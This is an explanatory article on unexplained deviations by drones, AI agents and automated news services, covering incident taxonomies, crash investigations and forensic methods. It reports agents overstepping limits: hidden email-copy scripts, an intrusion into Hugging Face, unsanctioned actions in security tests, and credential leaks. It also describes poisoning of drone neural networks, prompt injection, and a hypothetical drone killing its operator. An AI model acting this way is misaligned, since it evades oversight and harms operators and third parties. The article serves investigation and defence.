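# Unexplained deviations by deployed AI systems: incidents, investigation, attribution and reporting

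## What is an unexplained deviation?

An unexplained deviation is behaviour that falls outside an automated system's specification, instructions or evident purpose, and whose cause the available evidence does not establish. These systems include delivery drones, automated news services and AI agents, which pursue tasks by taking actions through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Engineers have classified computer failures for decades, but agents make this harder because they form plans while they run, so an investigator cannot always trace an action to a line of code or a person's order.

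Two hypothetical cases illustrate the problem. In the first, a drone delivering a parcel across a town turns off its planned route, flies several hundred metres in the wrong direction and lands in a car park. The drone's log has an entry for a command to change course. The log of the ground station, the computer the operator uses to follow and steer the flight, has no such entry, and the operator on duty denies sending the command.

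In the second hypothetical case, an automated service writes short summaries of local business news for a regional website. One night it publishes a series of items on national politics. No editor asked for them, and nobody admits to changing the settings.

The entry in the drone's log is a *claimed command*, meaning a command that appears as received in a log or in the system's own account but that no authorised person confirms giving. The entry proves only that some software wrote it. The source could have been a message from the operator, a message from a stranger, or a routine inside the drone that records its own decisions in the same format. The political items are *off-pattern content*, which is output outside a system's established range of topics, tone, format or accuracy, even if it is true and well written.

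### Three standards that can disagree

A deviation is a departure from a standard. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a widely used vocabulary, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. This can happen because the system does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Because of the second possibility, the written specification (design documents, settings, standing rules) cannot be the only standard. The system's evident purpose is also a standard, and so is the instruction for the task at hand if the system takes orders.

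A system can meet one of these and break another. Suppose the news service's specification requires it to summarise the most-read articles in five named feeds, and an election fills those feeds with politics. The political items comply with the specification even though they are not local business news.

An agent can follow an instruction and still deviate from its specification, as in an example from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). A car dealership's agent has standing instructions to act as a car salesman, and a customer asks it to research something unrelated. If the agent complies, it follows the customer's instruction but departs from the role the dealership specified.

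Following instructions can conflict with their purpose, as happened in a real case from ordinary company use. TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* describes a finding by NordLayer, a security vendor with an interest in such findings. An engineer told an AI coding assistant to examine proposed software changes, and the project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords and other credentials. In 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the entire file and sent its contents to an external AI service. The instructions called for opening that file, but exposing the company's passwords served nobody's purpose. The assistant later went beyond the instructions as well. When it worked on a fresh copy of the project without the file, it collected all the environment variables on the computer (settings that programs read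 when they start), which exposed more passwords.

The hypothetical drone may have violated only its instruction, the flight plan. If its specification includes steering around obstacles and a crane stood on the route, the turn was consistent with both the specification and the drone's purpose, and only the log entry would still need explaining.

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind proposed a similar division in 2018. As Analytics India Magazine summarises it, they separated the ideal specification (what the designers wish for), the design specification (the blueprint they build from) and the revealed specification (how the system behaves). In those terms, a deviation is a gap between the revealed specification and either of the other two. The scheme has no separate category for the user's current instruction, which matters more now that people give agents a new task every few minutes.

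### The parts of a deployed system

An agent or a chatbot is built around a model, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next chunk, as Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* explains; an agent adds a goal and tools, and the model then selects a step, receives the result and selects the next step.

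The model itself only produces text. Software around it, called scaffolding, assembles each input from the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer or operator places before every conversation or task), the user's request, and the results of earlier steps. When the model's output is a request to use a tool, the scaffolding runs the tool. Errors can arise in the scaffolding without any change in the model. Ezell and colleagues mention that a programming agent might fail to fix a bug because the scaffolding does not pass on all the error messages.

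A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. In a long task, the software therefore replaces the earlier history with a summary, which is called compaction, and the model continues from that summary.

Permissions and credentials determine what the tools can access. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent with remote access to its user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. If the agent had had read-only access, the same choices would have done no damage.

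A drone has a flight controller, sensors and a radio link instead of most of this, and it depends on satellite positioning. Avižienis and colleagues place GPS in a system's environment, along with its users, administrators and any intruders. The drone's estimate of its position therefore comes partly from outside signals that its operator does not control.

The developer builds and trains the system, and the operator sets it up for a purpose and runs it. One company can do both. When two companies share the work, each has part of the evidence. The developer holds the training records, and the operator usually knows the permissions and local settings.

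Logs are the records that all these parts write as they work. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a source who said that banks need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did there and whether a person approved. Some banks also keep those records where the agents can't access them. If an agent can edit its own log, the log is much weaker evidence for an investigator.

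### Four families of cause

In a *fault*, a component, sensor, program or model fails to work as designed, as when corrupted memory makes the drone's software read an old message as a new command. In a *misconfiguration*, working components are set up wrongly, as when someone points the news service at the politics feed. In *outside interference*, an unauthorised party causes the behaviour, perhaps by sending the drone a false signal or planting instructions in an article that the news service reads. With an *unintended goal*, the system steers towards an outcome that its developers and operators did not intend, often because training rewarded it. For example, a news service trained to win clicks might drift into politics because political stories win more clicks.

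Any of the four could produce the same turn or the same headline, so investigators have to test the records and the system itself to tell them apart. Several can also act together. Avižienis and colleagues hold that an outside attack causes an error only if a weakness inside the system lets it through. Ezell and colleagues apply this to agents. When hidden text on a web page leads an agent to send a user's private data to a stranger, the text is one cause, and software that failed to screen the agent's inputs is another. They add that causes in the system can be hard to separate from causes in its surroundings, and advise analysts to choose the category that best helps them find a remedy.

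Misconfiguration and model behaviour both contributed to deviations in cybersecurity tests at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to Live Science, agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs. Set-up errors in some tasks had made the intended objective difficult or impossible to reach in the expected way, and some agents then looked for other ways forward, outside the scope of the test. The set-up errors alone do not explain why the agents did not stop and report that they were stuck.

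### Why "unexplained" describes the evidence

*Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article, describes an incident involving one of OpenAI's own agents, which the company reported on 18 November 2026. It happened on 17 October during a training run with an internal research model, so no customer was involved. The agent's task was to write a document on health and fitness priorities. Compaction then replaced its history with a summary, which was accurate and still described the fitness document, but the agent went looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it found none, it assumed that a "colleague" had rebuilt the environment, and it prepared scripts that would add a hidden recipient to outgoing email. The scripts never ran and no email was sent. OpenAI's automatic monitoring found the case.

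The Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* quotes OpenAI's suggestion that the agent's behaviour on 17 October might stem from training meant to make models resist prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an agent reads. OpenAI said it was "uncertain", so the deviation was unexplained as of that report. Further experiments on the model could change this. "Unexplained" describes the state of the evidence on a given date and does not imply that the system is mysterious or the cause exotic.

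Even a settled explanation is a judgement from evidence. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and they count attacks as well as breakdowns as faults. OpenAI made such a judgement about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone "may have played a part" in combination.

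Whether a deviation counts as explained also depends on who holds the evidence. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the ledger's figures for 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. Only 24% of the incidents had full disclosure of the root cause, and only 12% had disclosure of the exact model and version. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Manifold used its own judgement about what counts as full disclosure. Still, in most of these cases an outside reader cannot check the cause, even if the company involved knows it.

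### Deployment, internal use and testing

Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's life into development and use, with development ending when the system passes all its acceptance tests. AI companies work in more stages. In training, they adjust the model. In testing, they measure it on set tasks, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. In internal use, the developer's own staff work with a model that may not be available to the public. In deployment, the system serves customers or the public. The email scripts belong to training and the leaked passwords to deployment.

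The best-known case of 2026 happened during testing. In July, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In its summary, OpenAI says this happened during cybersecurity evaluations and attributes it mainly to an internal-only research model with reduced safeguards. The agents gained internet access and entered systems belonging to third parties. It made little difference to those third parties that OpenAI had not released the model.

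However, the setting of a case limits what it can prove. An agent in a hacking test has a task, and often a freedom, that an office assistant never gets, so AISI's 10 runs in 122 can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents leave their tasks. A clean test record also doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before it restored limited use.

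### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Deviation is a matter of what a system did. The most widely used official terms sort events by harm instead. They come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, for which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew up the definitions. An *AI incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

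- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions and ranks severity from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster.

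If the hypothetical drone has an AI system on board, coming down among pedestrians without touching anyone is a hazard, while breaking a windscreen is an incident, even if the cause is the same. The political items might be neither if they are accurate and hurt nobody. A false story about a named person could make the night's run an incident, because the OECD counts disinformation and damage to a person's reputation among the harms to rights. An incident need not involve a deviation, since the OECD includes misuse, where a system may do exactly what its user asks. Harm can also occur before deployment. Perset and Aranda give the example of training a model on proprietary information in breach of copyright.

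A *near miss* is an event that could foreseeably have caused harm or loss of control but did not. The OECD classifies near misses as hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts them as incidents, so the same event can add to one collection's incident total but not another's. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the distinction between incidents and near misses as an unsettled question. Reporting laws use their own, narrower definitions.

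The unrun email scripts are hard to classify. If the training environment had no connection to a real mail server, no email from that run could have reached a stranger, and the danger was that a later, deployed model would behave the same way. That would still be a hazard under the OECD's definition, because hazards can arise at any stage of a system's life. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The email case became public because OpenAI's monitoring caught it and the company chose to publish it.

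## Why do drones leave their route when no one admits giving the command?

A drone's flight controller works out many times a second where the aircraft should go. Besides orders from people, it uses a stored route, an estimate of the drone's position, sensor readings, boundaries and emergency routines, any of which can turn the aircraft without an order. The completed investigations described below found software errors, unsuitable settings, faulty parts and, in one crash, a switch in the wrong position. None of them traced a drone's movement to a command from a stranger.

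### From the stored mission to the motors

Most automated flights follow a stored mission, a list of points with a height for each. Widely used open-source autopilot software such as PX4 or ArduPilot compares the drone's estimated position with the list and adjusts the motors to reduce any difference. If someone loads an old file or types a wrong coordinate, the drone follows the file and makes a turn that nobody remembers ordering. Investigators can find this kind of misconfiguration fairly easily by comparing the file on the drone with the operator's copy and checking when each changed.

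The control link from the ground can carry a genuine command that nobody meant to give. On 25 March 2025 a Phoenix Wings Orca drone shut down in flight and crashed in a wood near Coventry. The AAIB, Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a software bug combined with a loss of synchronisation between the pilot and a safety pilot. The safety pilot's hand controller had been set to "disarm", which stops the motors, since before take-off. In such a case both pilots can truthfully deny ordering a shutdown.

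A received command should leave an entry in the drone's log and a matching entry on the ground, but it is harder to establish who sent it. PX4 and ArduPilot can exchange messages in a format called MAVLink, where every message carries a number identifying its sender. A stranger can copy that number unless the operator has turned on cryptographic signatures.

A log of commands also doesn't prove what the aircraft did. A Tekever AR3 on a training flight in Wales in March 2025 suddenly pitched down, banked and hit the ground. Its log recorded the commands from the ground and the software's commands to the servos, the small motors that move the control surfaces. According to the AAIB, it did not record the positions the servos reached. The manufacturer concluded that a servo had most probably failed.

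An autopilot can only estimate the drone's position, using satellite positioning, motion sensors, a barometer and sometimes cameras. One bad input can make that estimate wrong even when nothing is wrong with the mission or the link. Over Durham in March 2025, one drone in a swarm of 540 climbed out of formation to 196 metres, beyond its permitted area. Its motors then cut out automatically and it fell into a hedge. The AAIB (2025) reports that the operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the position and height estimates, so the software calculated that the drone was sinking and added thrust.

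Surroundings can have the same effect on a drone that has no fault. The AAIB (2025) records a camera drone that lost its satellite position while filming inside a building, drifted off track, hit a wall and fell onto an extra. In October 2024, a DJI M300 surveying the Thames from about a metre above the water dropped into the river when its pilot paused the mission. The official record gives no cause. *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 13* (2025), published by CHIRP, a confidential reporting scheme for aviation, attributes the fall to the downward-looking sensors, whose readings over water may have conflicted with the height the drone calculated from air pressure. CHIRP bases this on the manual, which warns against relying on those sensors over water, and cites no flight data.

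A geofence is a software boundary that a drone should not cross, and crossing it can trigger a programmed response. In June 2023, a Malloy T150 under manual control breached its geofence and switched to an automated flight mode, which nobody had ordered. The pilot reduced the throttle and switched back to manual. The AAIB found that the pilot then lost control because the throttle was too low for the switch back. An investigator can tell the first mode change from a command because a log would show it immediately after the breach.

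If the control link fails, the drone starts its *lost-link procedure*, the behaviour its makers or operators programmed for that event. Some drones return home, some land where they are, and others circle. The AAIB reports that in February 2025 a Tekever AR5 flew a holding pattern after somebody disconnected a laptop at its ground station and the station lost power. It circled until the crew restored communication and brought it back. The procedure worked, but to an observer the drone would have seemed to turn without a command.

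In Brixton, south London, in January 2018, winds beyond its limits pushed an Aeryon Skyranger out of position. The combination of a position warning and an automatic attempt to return home triggered a software error, which commanded a landing away from home. According to the AAIB, the link failed only during the descent, probably because the drone had drifted over a five-storey building and out of radio sight. An investigator who knew that the link had failed and the drone had come down in the wrong place, but not the order of events, could easily have mistaken the link failure for the cause.

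Some drones also carry learned components, such as neural networks that recognise obstacles, landing pads or targets in camera images. The network's output goes to the flight controller as an instruction to move, so if the network misreads an image, the drone can turn even though all the hardware works. An ordinary log may record the instruction but not why the network produced it.

### False positions and false commands

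An attacker can divert a drone by sending it a false command or a false position. A false command works only if it gets through the control link and the drone accepts it. It then changes the drone's destination or flight mode, while the drone's position estimate stays correct. The drone's log contains a command that is missing from the ground log, and the recorded track shows the drone leaving its route.

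False position signals, known as spoofing, can take a drone off its route without changing its mission. A transmitter imitates positioning satellites, so the drone's receiver calculates the wrong position. The autopilot steers until this calculated position matches the planned one, which puts the drone off its route by the size of the error, in the opposite direction. If the receiver places the drone 300 metres east of its true position, the drone ends up 300 metres west of its route, while its log shows it on course.

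An investigator who suspects spoofing needs evidence that doesn't depend on the drone's position estimate, such as radar, camera images or the place where the drone came down. The log may still show signs of spoofing, such as sudden jumps in position or time, unusually strong satellite signals, or motion sensors that disagree with the satellite track. An attacker who shifts the position slowly leaves smaller discrepancies.

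Jamming only masks the signal with noise, leaving the receiver without a position. The drone then drifts, falls back on other sensors or starts an emergency routine. In the hypothetical delivery flight, an automatic change of mode after the drone lost its position might explain the command entry in its log, but spoofing alone would not.

The two kinds of attack can also work together. The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026) recalls that Iran says it captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011 by jamming it and feeding it false positions. Observers understood that the drone, if it lost its link, would circle until the link returned or the fuel ran out. Jamming would have started the circling, and false signals could then have shifted the circle. This would fit Iran's account, though that account is still only Iran's claim.

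Faults can have the same effects as either attack. The Durham drone had a wrong satellite position even though no attacker was involved. In the White Waltham crash, described below, the drone could not receive satellite signals because extra computing hardware on its chassis interfered with them.

### What investigators established

On 2 August 2010 the remote pilot of a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost the data link to the aircraft. Its software should then have made it land. Phelps reports in *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* that it flew on for about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the restricted zone around Washington before the crew regained control and landed it. The Navy said it had found and corrected a software fault, although its investigation was still under way. That fault explains why the helicopter didn't land. The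 loss of the link was a separate failure, and Phelps gives no reason for it.

Mark's *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?* describes a similar case, in which a US Army RQ-7 Shadow lost its link one January and did not return home as such drones normally do. The problem in both cases was that the aircraft needed an internal order to change course and never received one.

An investigation can identify the failed part without finding out what was wrong with it. AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) covers a fixed-wing test drone that flew over Salisbury Plain on 11 December 2025. Shortly after launch, the ground station lost command and control, and the drone left its geofenced area. The crew could not restore accurate navigation. After confirming that the drone was not over a populated area, they ended the flight, and it fell vertically to the ground.

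The operator recovered the wreckage and found a fault in the navigation module, which it had built itself and was testing that day. It could not determine whether the hardware or the software was at fault. The module handled both visual navigation and the switch to alternatives such as GPS, so when it failed, nothing else could make the switch. The bulletin isn't entirely clear about the sequence. Its history of the flight attributes the drone's disregard of the geofence to the loss of control, while its technical section attributes the breach to the navigation fault. The operator fixed the design without settling either point, by moving the fallback logic into the flight control system and adding a clear warning for the pilot. The AAIB relied on a report form from the pilot, so the finding is largely the operator's own.

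On 2 April 2024, at White Waltham airfield in Berkshire, a drone responded to a pilot's command with a manoeuvre that nobody had requested. The team was using the drone, a four-motor Malloy T005, to test new software for tracking objects by camera. It could not acquire a satellite signal, so the team could not set a geofence. AAIB's *UAS Malloy T005* (2025) reports that the pilot initially planned to abort. He decided to go ahead after hearing that a colleague had flown without a geofence before, on condition that both ways of triggering the emergency shutdown worked in a ground test.

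When the pilot selected the automatic mode, the drone climbed and veered left. He shouted "kill, kill, kill" and sent the shutdown command from his main controller. Unlike the software on the company's other drones, the T005's software ignored that command in automatic mode. He then used the backup controller, and the drone came down on two parked, empty aircraft.

The operator found that it had tested the new mode in a simulator using the flight model of another drone, which had less power for its weight and a slower throttle. On the real T005, the same settings caused too much thrust, and poorly tuned feedback loops corrected the error too slowly. The software also allowed the drone to roll to 60 degrees, twice the limit on the company's larger T150. Most of this is misconfiguration, since the components worked but people had set them up for a different aircraft.

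The flight team also did not believe that the backup controller had triggered the shutdown, but the logs showed that it had. People can be sincerely mistaken about whether a command took effect, as well as about whether they gave one. CHIRP adds that when the drone turned, the pilot could have switched the automatic mode off again, removing the condition that blocked the shutdown. It suggests that the crew may have tried the emergency shutdown first because they had planned for it beforehand.

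Amazon's crashes in Oregon are harder to report accurately because accounts of the cause differ. On 16 December 2024, an MK30 delivery drone at the company's test range near Pendleton cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet and fell. Four minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that both flew in light rain. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* summarises Bloomberg's explanation, based on records from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. In that account, the drones' lidar, which measures distance with laser light, gave false readings. Rain made the readings worse, and a software change had made the sensors more sensitive. The software registered a landing and shut the motors down.

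The MK30 also lacked a safeguard that the earlier MK27 had. The MK27 carried squat switches (metal prongs that the ground pushes in on landing), and Futurism cites a source who told Bloomberg that its software was designed to confirm a landing only when two of its three sensors agreed. Under that rule, one wrong lidar reading could not have stopped the motors by itself.

Sources disagree about the role of rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update and mentions neither rain nor the missing switches. The software update is therefore the best-supported part of the explanation. Both drones were running the same new software, which also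 explains why they failed alike within four minutes, a pattern that might otherwise suggest an attack.

The disputed detail also appears in the OECD's incident monitor, where a machine-written entry, *Amazon Drone Incident*, says that the sensors mistook rain for the ground. The entry classifies the crashes as an AI incident because they damaged property, namely the drones themselves. The site warns readers not to treat its entries as the OECD's official view.

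Some losses of control are never explained. On 4 July 2019 an Alauda Airspeeder, a large unmanned aircraft, escaped its operator's control near Goodwood in Sussex. It climbed to 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, and then fell close to houses. In *Final Report UAV vicinity Goodwood West Sussex UK 4 july 2019* (2021), the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch said it could not establish why control failed, and found that the emergency shutdown had also failed. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau notes many similar events in which an unmanned aircraft fell or flew away.

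In smaller cases, the operator may give up the evidence before anyone examines it. In November 2024, a DJI Avata 2 reportedly stopped responding to its pilot, crossed a road, flew over a football match and entered a spectator stand without hitting anyone. The AAIB reports that the operator returned the drone to the manufacturer under warranty and that the manufacturer agreed to replace it.

### Cases still open in 2026

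NATO's RQ-4D Phoenix drones fly reconnaissance missions over the Black Sea from Sigonella in Sicily. On 10 November 2026, one of them made several circuits between northern Turkey and Crimea and then transmitted code 7600. The Vietnamese newspaper An Ninh Thủ Đô reports, based on public tracking data, that the drone then appeared to switch to autonomous flight, break off its mission and head for base. Nobody has publicly established the cause. The newspaper mentions foreign electronic warfare as a possibility but says no evidence confirms it.

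An aircraft's transponder sends code 7600 to alert air traffic controllers to a loss of two-way radio contact. On a drone, the code may also mean that the link to the operators has failed. When another RQ-4D sent it in April, ItaMilRadar (2026), an Italian site that tracks military flights, explained that the code does not necessarily indicate a serious emergency on board.

Earlier flights show why investigators can conclude little from the code alone. In August 2023 an RQ-4D sent it over eastern Bulgaria and turned for home, probably automatically. Contact returned over the Ionian Sea and the drone resumed its mission, according to ItaMilRadar's *Radio failure for MAGMA* (2023). ItaMilRadar's *A long and unusual mission for MAGMA* (2025) describes another that sent the code in June 2025 and continued its mission. On 20 November 2026 Vesti.ru's *Разведывательный дрон НАТО снова потерял связь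 над Черным морем* (2026), a Russian state-media report that cites the news agency TASS, counted the fifth such event of the year. That drone also kept flying back and forth over the sea. If the RQ-4D's lost-link procedure normally sends it home, the drones that continued probably still had a working control link and had lost only voice contact with controllers.

The registrations in these reports show that the flights of August 2023, June 2025, April 2026 and 10 November 2026 involved four different aircraft, so one defective airframe cannot explain them all. A weakness in the shared design, trouble with radio coverage or deliberate jamming could explain them. Jamming confined to the Black Sea fits the July 2026 case poorly. TASS's *NATO recon drone reports communications failure during flight over Black Sea* quotes a source who placed the drone near Crete, flying in a square and still signalling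 a communications failure.

The November flight also shows how easily observers can mistake an ordinary manoeuvre for a deviation. On its way out, the drone changed direction several times over Albania. UA.News' *A NATO reconnaissance drone was spotted over the Black Sea* reports a theory, which it says is unconfirmed, that the drone was waiting for permission to enter North Macedonia's airspace. Public tracking gives positions and codes but not the mission plan or command log, which an outsider would need to tell a planned turn from an unplanned one.

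The same limit applies to a US Navy MQ-4C Triton that disappeared over the Persian Gulf on 9 April 2026 after signalling a lost link. TWZ (2026) reports that public data showed it turning suddenly towards Iran and descending fast. A failing aircraft can also turn and descend, so these movements don't establish that it was hijacked. The Aviationist describes Iran's claimed capture of the RQ-170 as a completely different scenario.

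A drone that strays across a border is also hard to investigate because its sender may never reveal the intended route. After a drone crashed near Kardam in north-eastern Bulgaria, Petar Cholakov of a Bulgarian defence industry association said the crash could have been caused by jamming, a navigation problem or a technical malfunction. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, he thought the drone had most likely been diverted but said it was too early to choose among the three explanations. He did not yet know the type of drone, which matters because a drone that navigates by camera leaves different evidence from one that relies on satellites.

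On 26 July 2026, fighter jets in Romania shot down a suspected Russian drone over the Black Sea, the third incursion in three days according to Fortune (2026). The repeated incursions could result from jamming along a regular route or from a deliberate test of Romania's defences. If someone planned the crossing, the drone did not deviate from its route. The mission stored in the drone's memory would show whether the crossing was planned, but investigators can read it only if they recover that memory.

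### What a missing antenna proves

Recovered hardware can sometimes rule out a command sent in flight. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya attack drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that wreckage from this strike and others on the city contained small Nvidia computers and no radio antennas. Without an antenna, the drone could not have received orders after launch. If it also had no antenna for satellite signals, it could not have received false positions either. Its behaviour in flight came from what its makers and operators had loaded before take-off and what its cameras captured on the way.

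The missing antenna does not show how the drone chose its target, because much older autopilots can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio. The drone's computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified which objects to attack. They concluded that operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that its software had then picked the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. These officials belong to one side in the war, though the physical evidence they describe is specific.

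The system's makers designed it to choose targets without a human order, so its choice of target was not a deviation, however serious the consequences. The drone may have deviated in the last moments of its flight, when it failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. An investigator who asked only who gave the order would miss this distinction, because the answer is "no one" for both the choice of target and the crash.

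### Linking a learned model to a crash

The computer in the Zaporizhzhia wreck was still readable, but often the wreck is missing. If the lost drone used *online learning*, meaning its neural network kept adjusting during flight, the operator has only the network as it was before take-off. *FIRA*, a paper by Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, proposes a way to reconstruct the changed network and test whether it caused the crash.

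Their main concern is poisoning, in which an attacker arranges the surroundings so that the drone learns something false. In their example, a drone learns to follow enemy tanks. The enemy paints a mark on its tanks, and the drone's network gradually comes to depend on the mark. When a tank without the mark appears, the drone loses its target and hovers, even though nobody has sent it a command and its hardware works. It is then easy to shoot down.

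Before the flight, FIRA analyses the drone's software and draws a graph of which modules pass data to which others, from the camera to the motors. It then adds the neural network to the graph. Tracking every neuron would take too much computing, so FIRA groups neurons that detect related visual features and ranks the groups by how strongly they influence each output, such as "obstacle" or "no obstacle".

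During the flight, FIRA sends two kinds of data to the ground: records of messages between modules, and updated weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) for the highest-ranked neuron groups. It doesn't send the camera images. Long-range drone radios typically carry 0.25 to 5 megabits per second, so it has to be selective. Each module gets a weight *w*, equal to its number of connections divided by that of the best-connected module. The module that handles MAVLink messages has 92 connections and the battery module has 2, so the battery's weight is 2/92, or about 0.02. The paper sets the interval between transmissions as

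*T* = *B* × *T*base / (*w* × (1 + Δ*D*))

where *B* is the available bandwidth, *T*base the module's normal interval and Δ*D* the rate at which its readings are changing. Well-connected modules with fast-changing readings therefore report more often. As printed, the formula also makes the intervals longer when there is more bandwidth, which is the opposite of what the method needs and may be a slip.

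After a crash, FIRA looks for the first abnormal change in motor power and works backwards through the graph, keeping only the paths where modules exchanged messages at the right time. If the neural network is on one of those paths, FIRA inserts the last weights it received into the ground copy. An existing detection program then checks this reconstruction for poisoning. Both steps are needed because a network can issue a correct instruction just before a gust of wind brings the drone down.

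Huang and colleagues tested the method on 48 simulated crashes, combining four missions (following a target, avoiding obstacles, navigating locally and landing automatically) with four versions of the autopilot software and three bandwidth settings. They poisoned the networks with visual marks. For the obstacle mission, they put marks on objects below the flight path, where the distance sensor showed a clear way ahead, so the network learned to treat the marks as a sign of safety.

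FIRA correctly blamed the network in 46 of the 48 crashes, and in 35 it identified every poisoned output. One miss came at the lowest bandwidth in a landing mission, where the data revealed some poisoned outputs but not the one that had caused the crash. The other came in a target-following case, where FIRA succeeded with about 70 neuron groups and with about 150, but failed with about 100. The groups added to reach 100 behaved normally and hid the signs of poisoning in the others.

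A poisoned network caused all 48 crashes behind the 95.8 per cent figure, so a program that blamed the network every time would have scored 100 per cent. The tests included no crashes from wind, a flat battery or a broken motor, so they can't show how often FIRA would blame a healthy network. They also took place entirely in simulation and covered only one type of camera-based network.

FIRA would also not settle the hypothetical delivery case, because it assumes that the radio channel is secure, that nobody is jamming it and that no attacker has altered the logs. A false command breaks the first assumption. FIRA would be useful for a drone with a learning component, after an investigator had ruled out the control link as the cause by other means.

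### Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment

None of the real accidents above turned out to involve an unintended goal. The best-known story of a drone pursuing such a goal is hypothetical. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites but sometimes had its strikes refused by a human operator. In Hamilton's account, the drone killed the operator because the operator was preventing it from earning points. When its training then penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

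The story spread quickly as a report of a real test. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) quotes the Air Force's denial of 2 June, which called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run the experiment, though he still thought the outcome plausible. His scenario is an argument about how training for points can go wrong, and no aircraft, flight log or simulation run supports it.

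## Why do news and chat systems start producing content they were not set up to produce?

AI-written news items and chat answers go through several stages before anyone reads them, and a change at any stage can alter the output. In the cases below where the operator published a cause, it was altered instructions, a retrained model, or faults in the computers and software that run the model. Other complaints concern systems that seem to have made errors at a fairly steady rate all along. Investigators therefore have to establish whether the output changed before asking why.

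### From source to reader

The hypothetical business-news service from the first section, which published politics one night, begins each item with *retrieval*, in which software collects articles from feeds or a web search and adds them to the model's input. If the feeds or search results change, the service writes competent summaries of the wrong material. The tone and format stay normal, but the topic is strange, the facts are outdated, or the source is unreliable.

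*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, reports that Microsoft's Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to say that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. It also reports that Google's Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk with a joke from a satirical programme on Radio France. Retrieval also gives outsiders a way to influence answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes researchers' concern that governments could use false stories to distort AI answers.

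Next, the scaffolding adds the system prompt. The prompt applies to every item the service writes, so an edit usually affects all output from the minute it takes effect. An instruction to discuss a subject can put that subject into unrelated items, and an instruction about style can change the tone of every item.

The model changes only when the developer trains it further or replaces it with another version. Either change tends to affect how the system writes in general. Items on every topic might become more flattering or more partisan, with no single phrase that an editor could search for. Restoring an old system prompt may reduce the effect, but it leaves the new model in place.

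The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Sampling* software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that the company's software discards unlikely tokens before picking one. It keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

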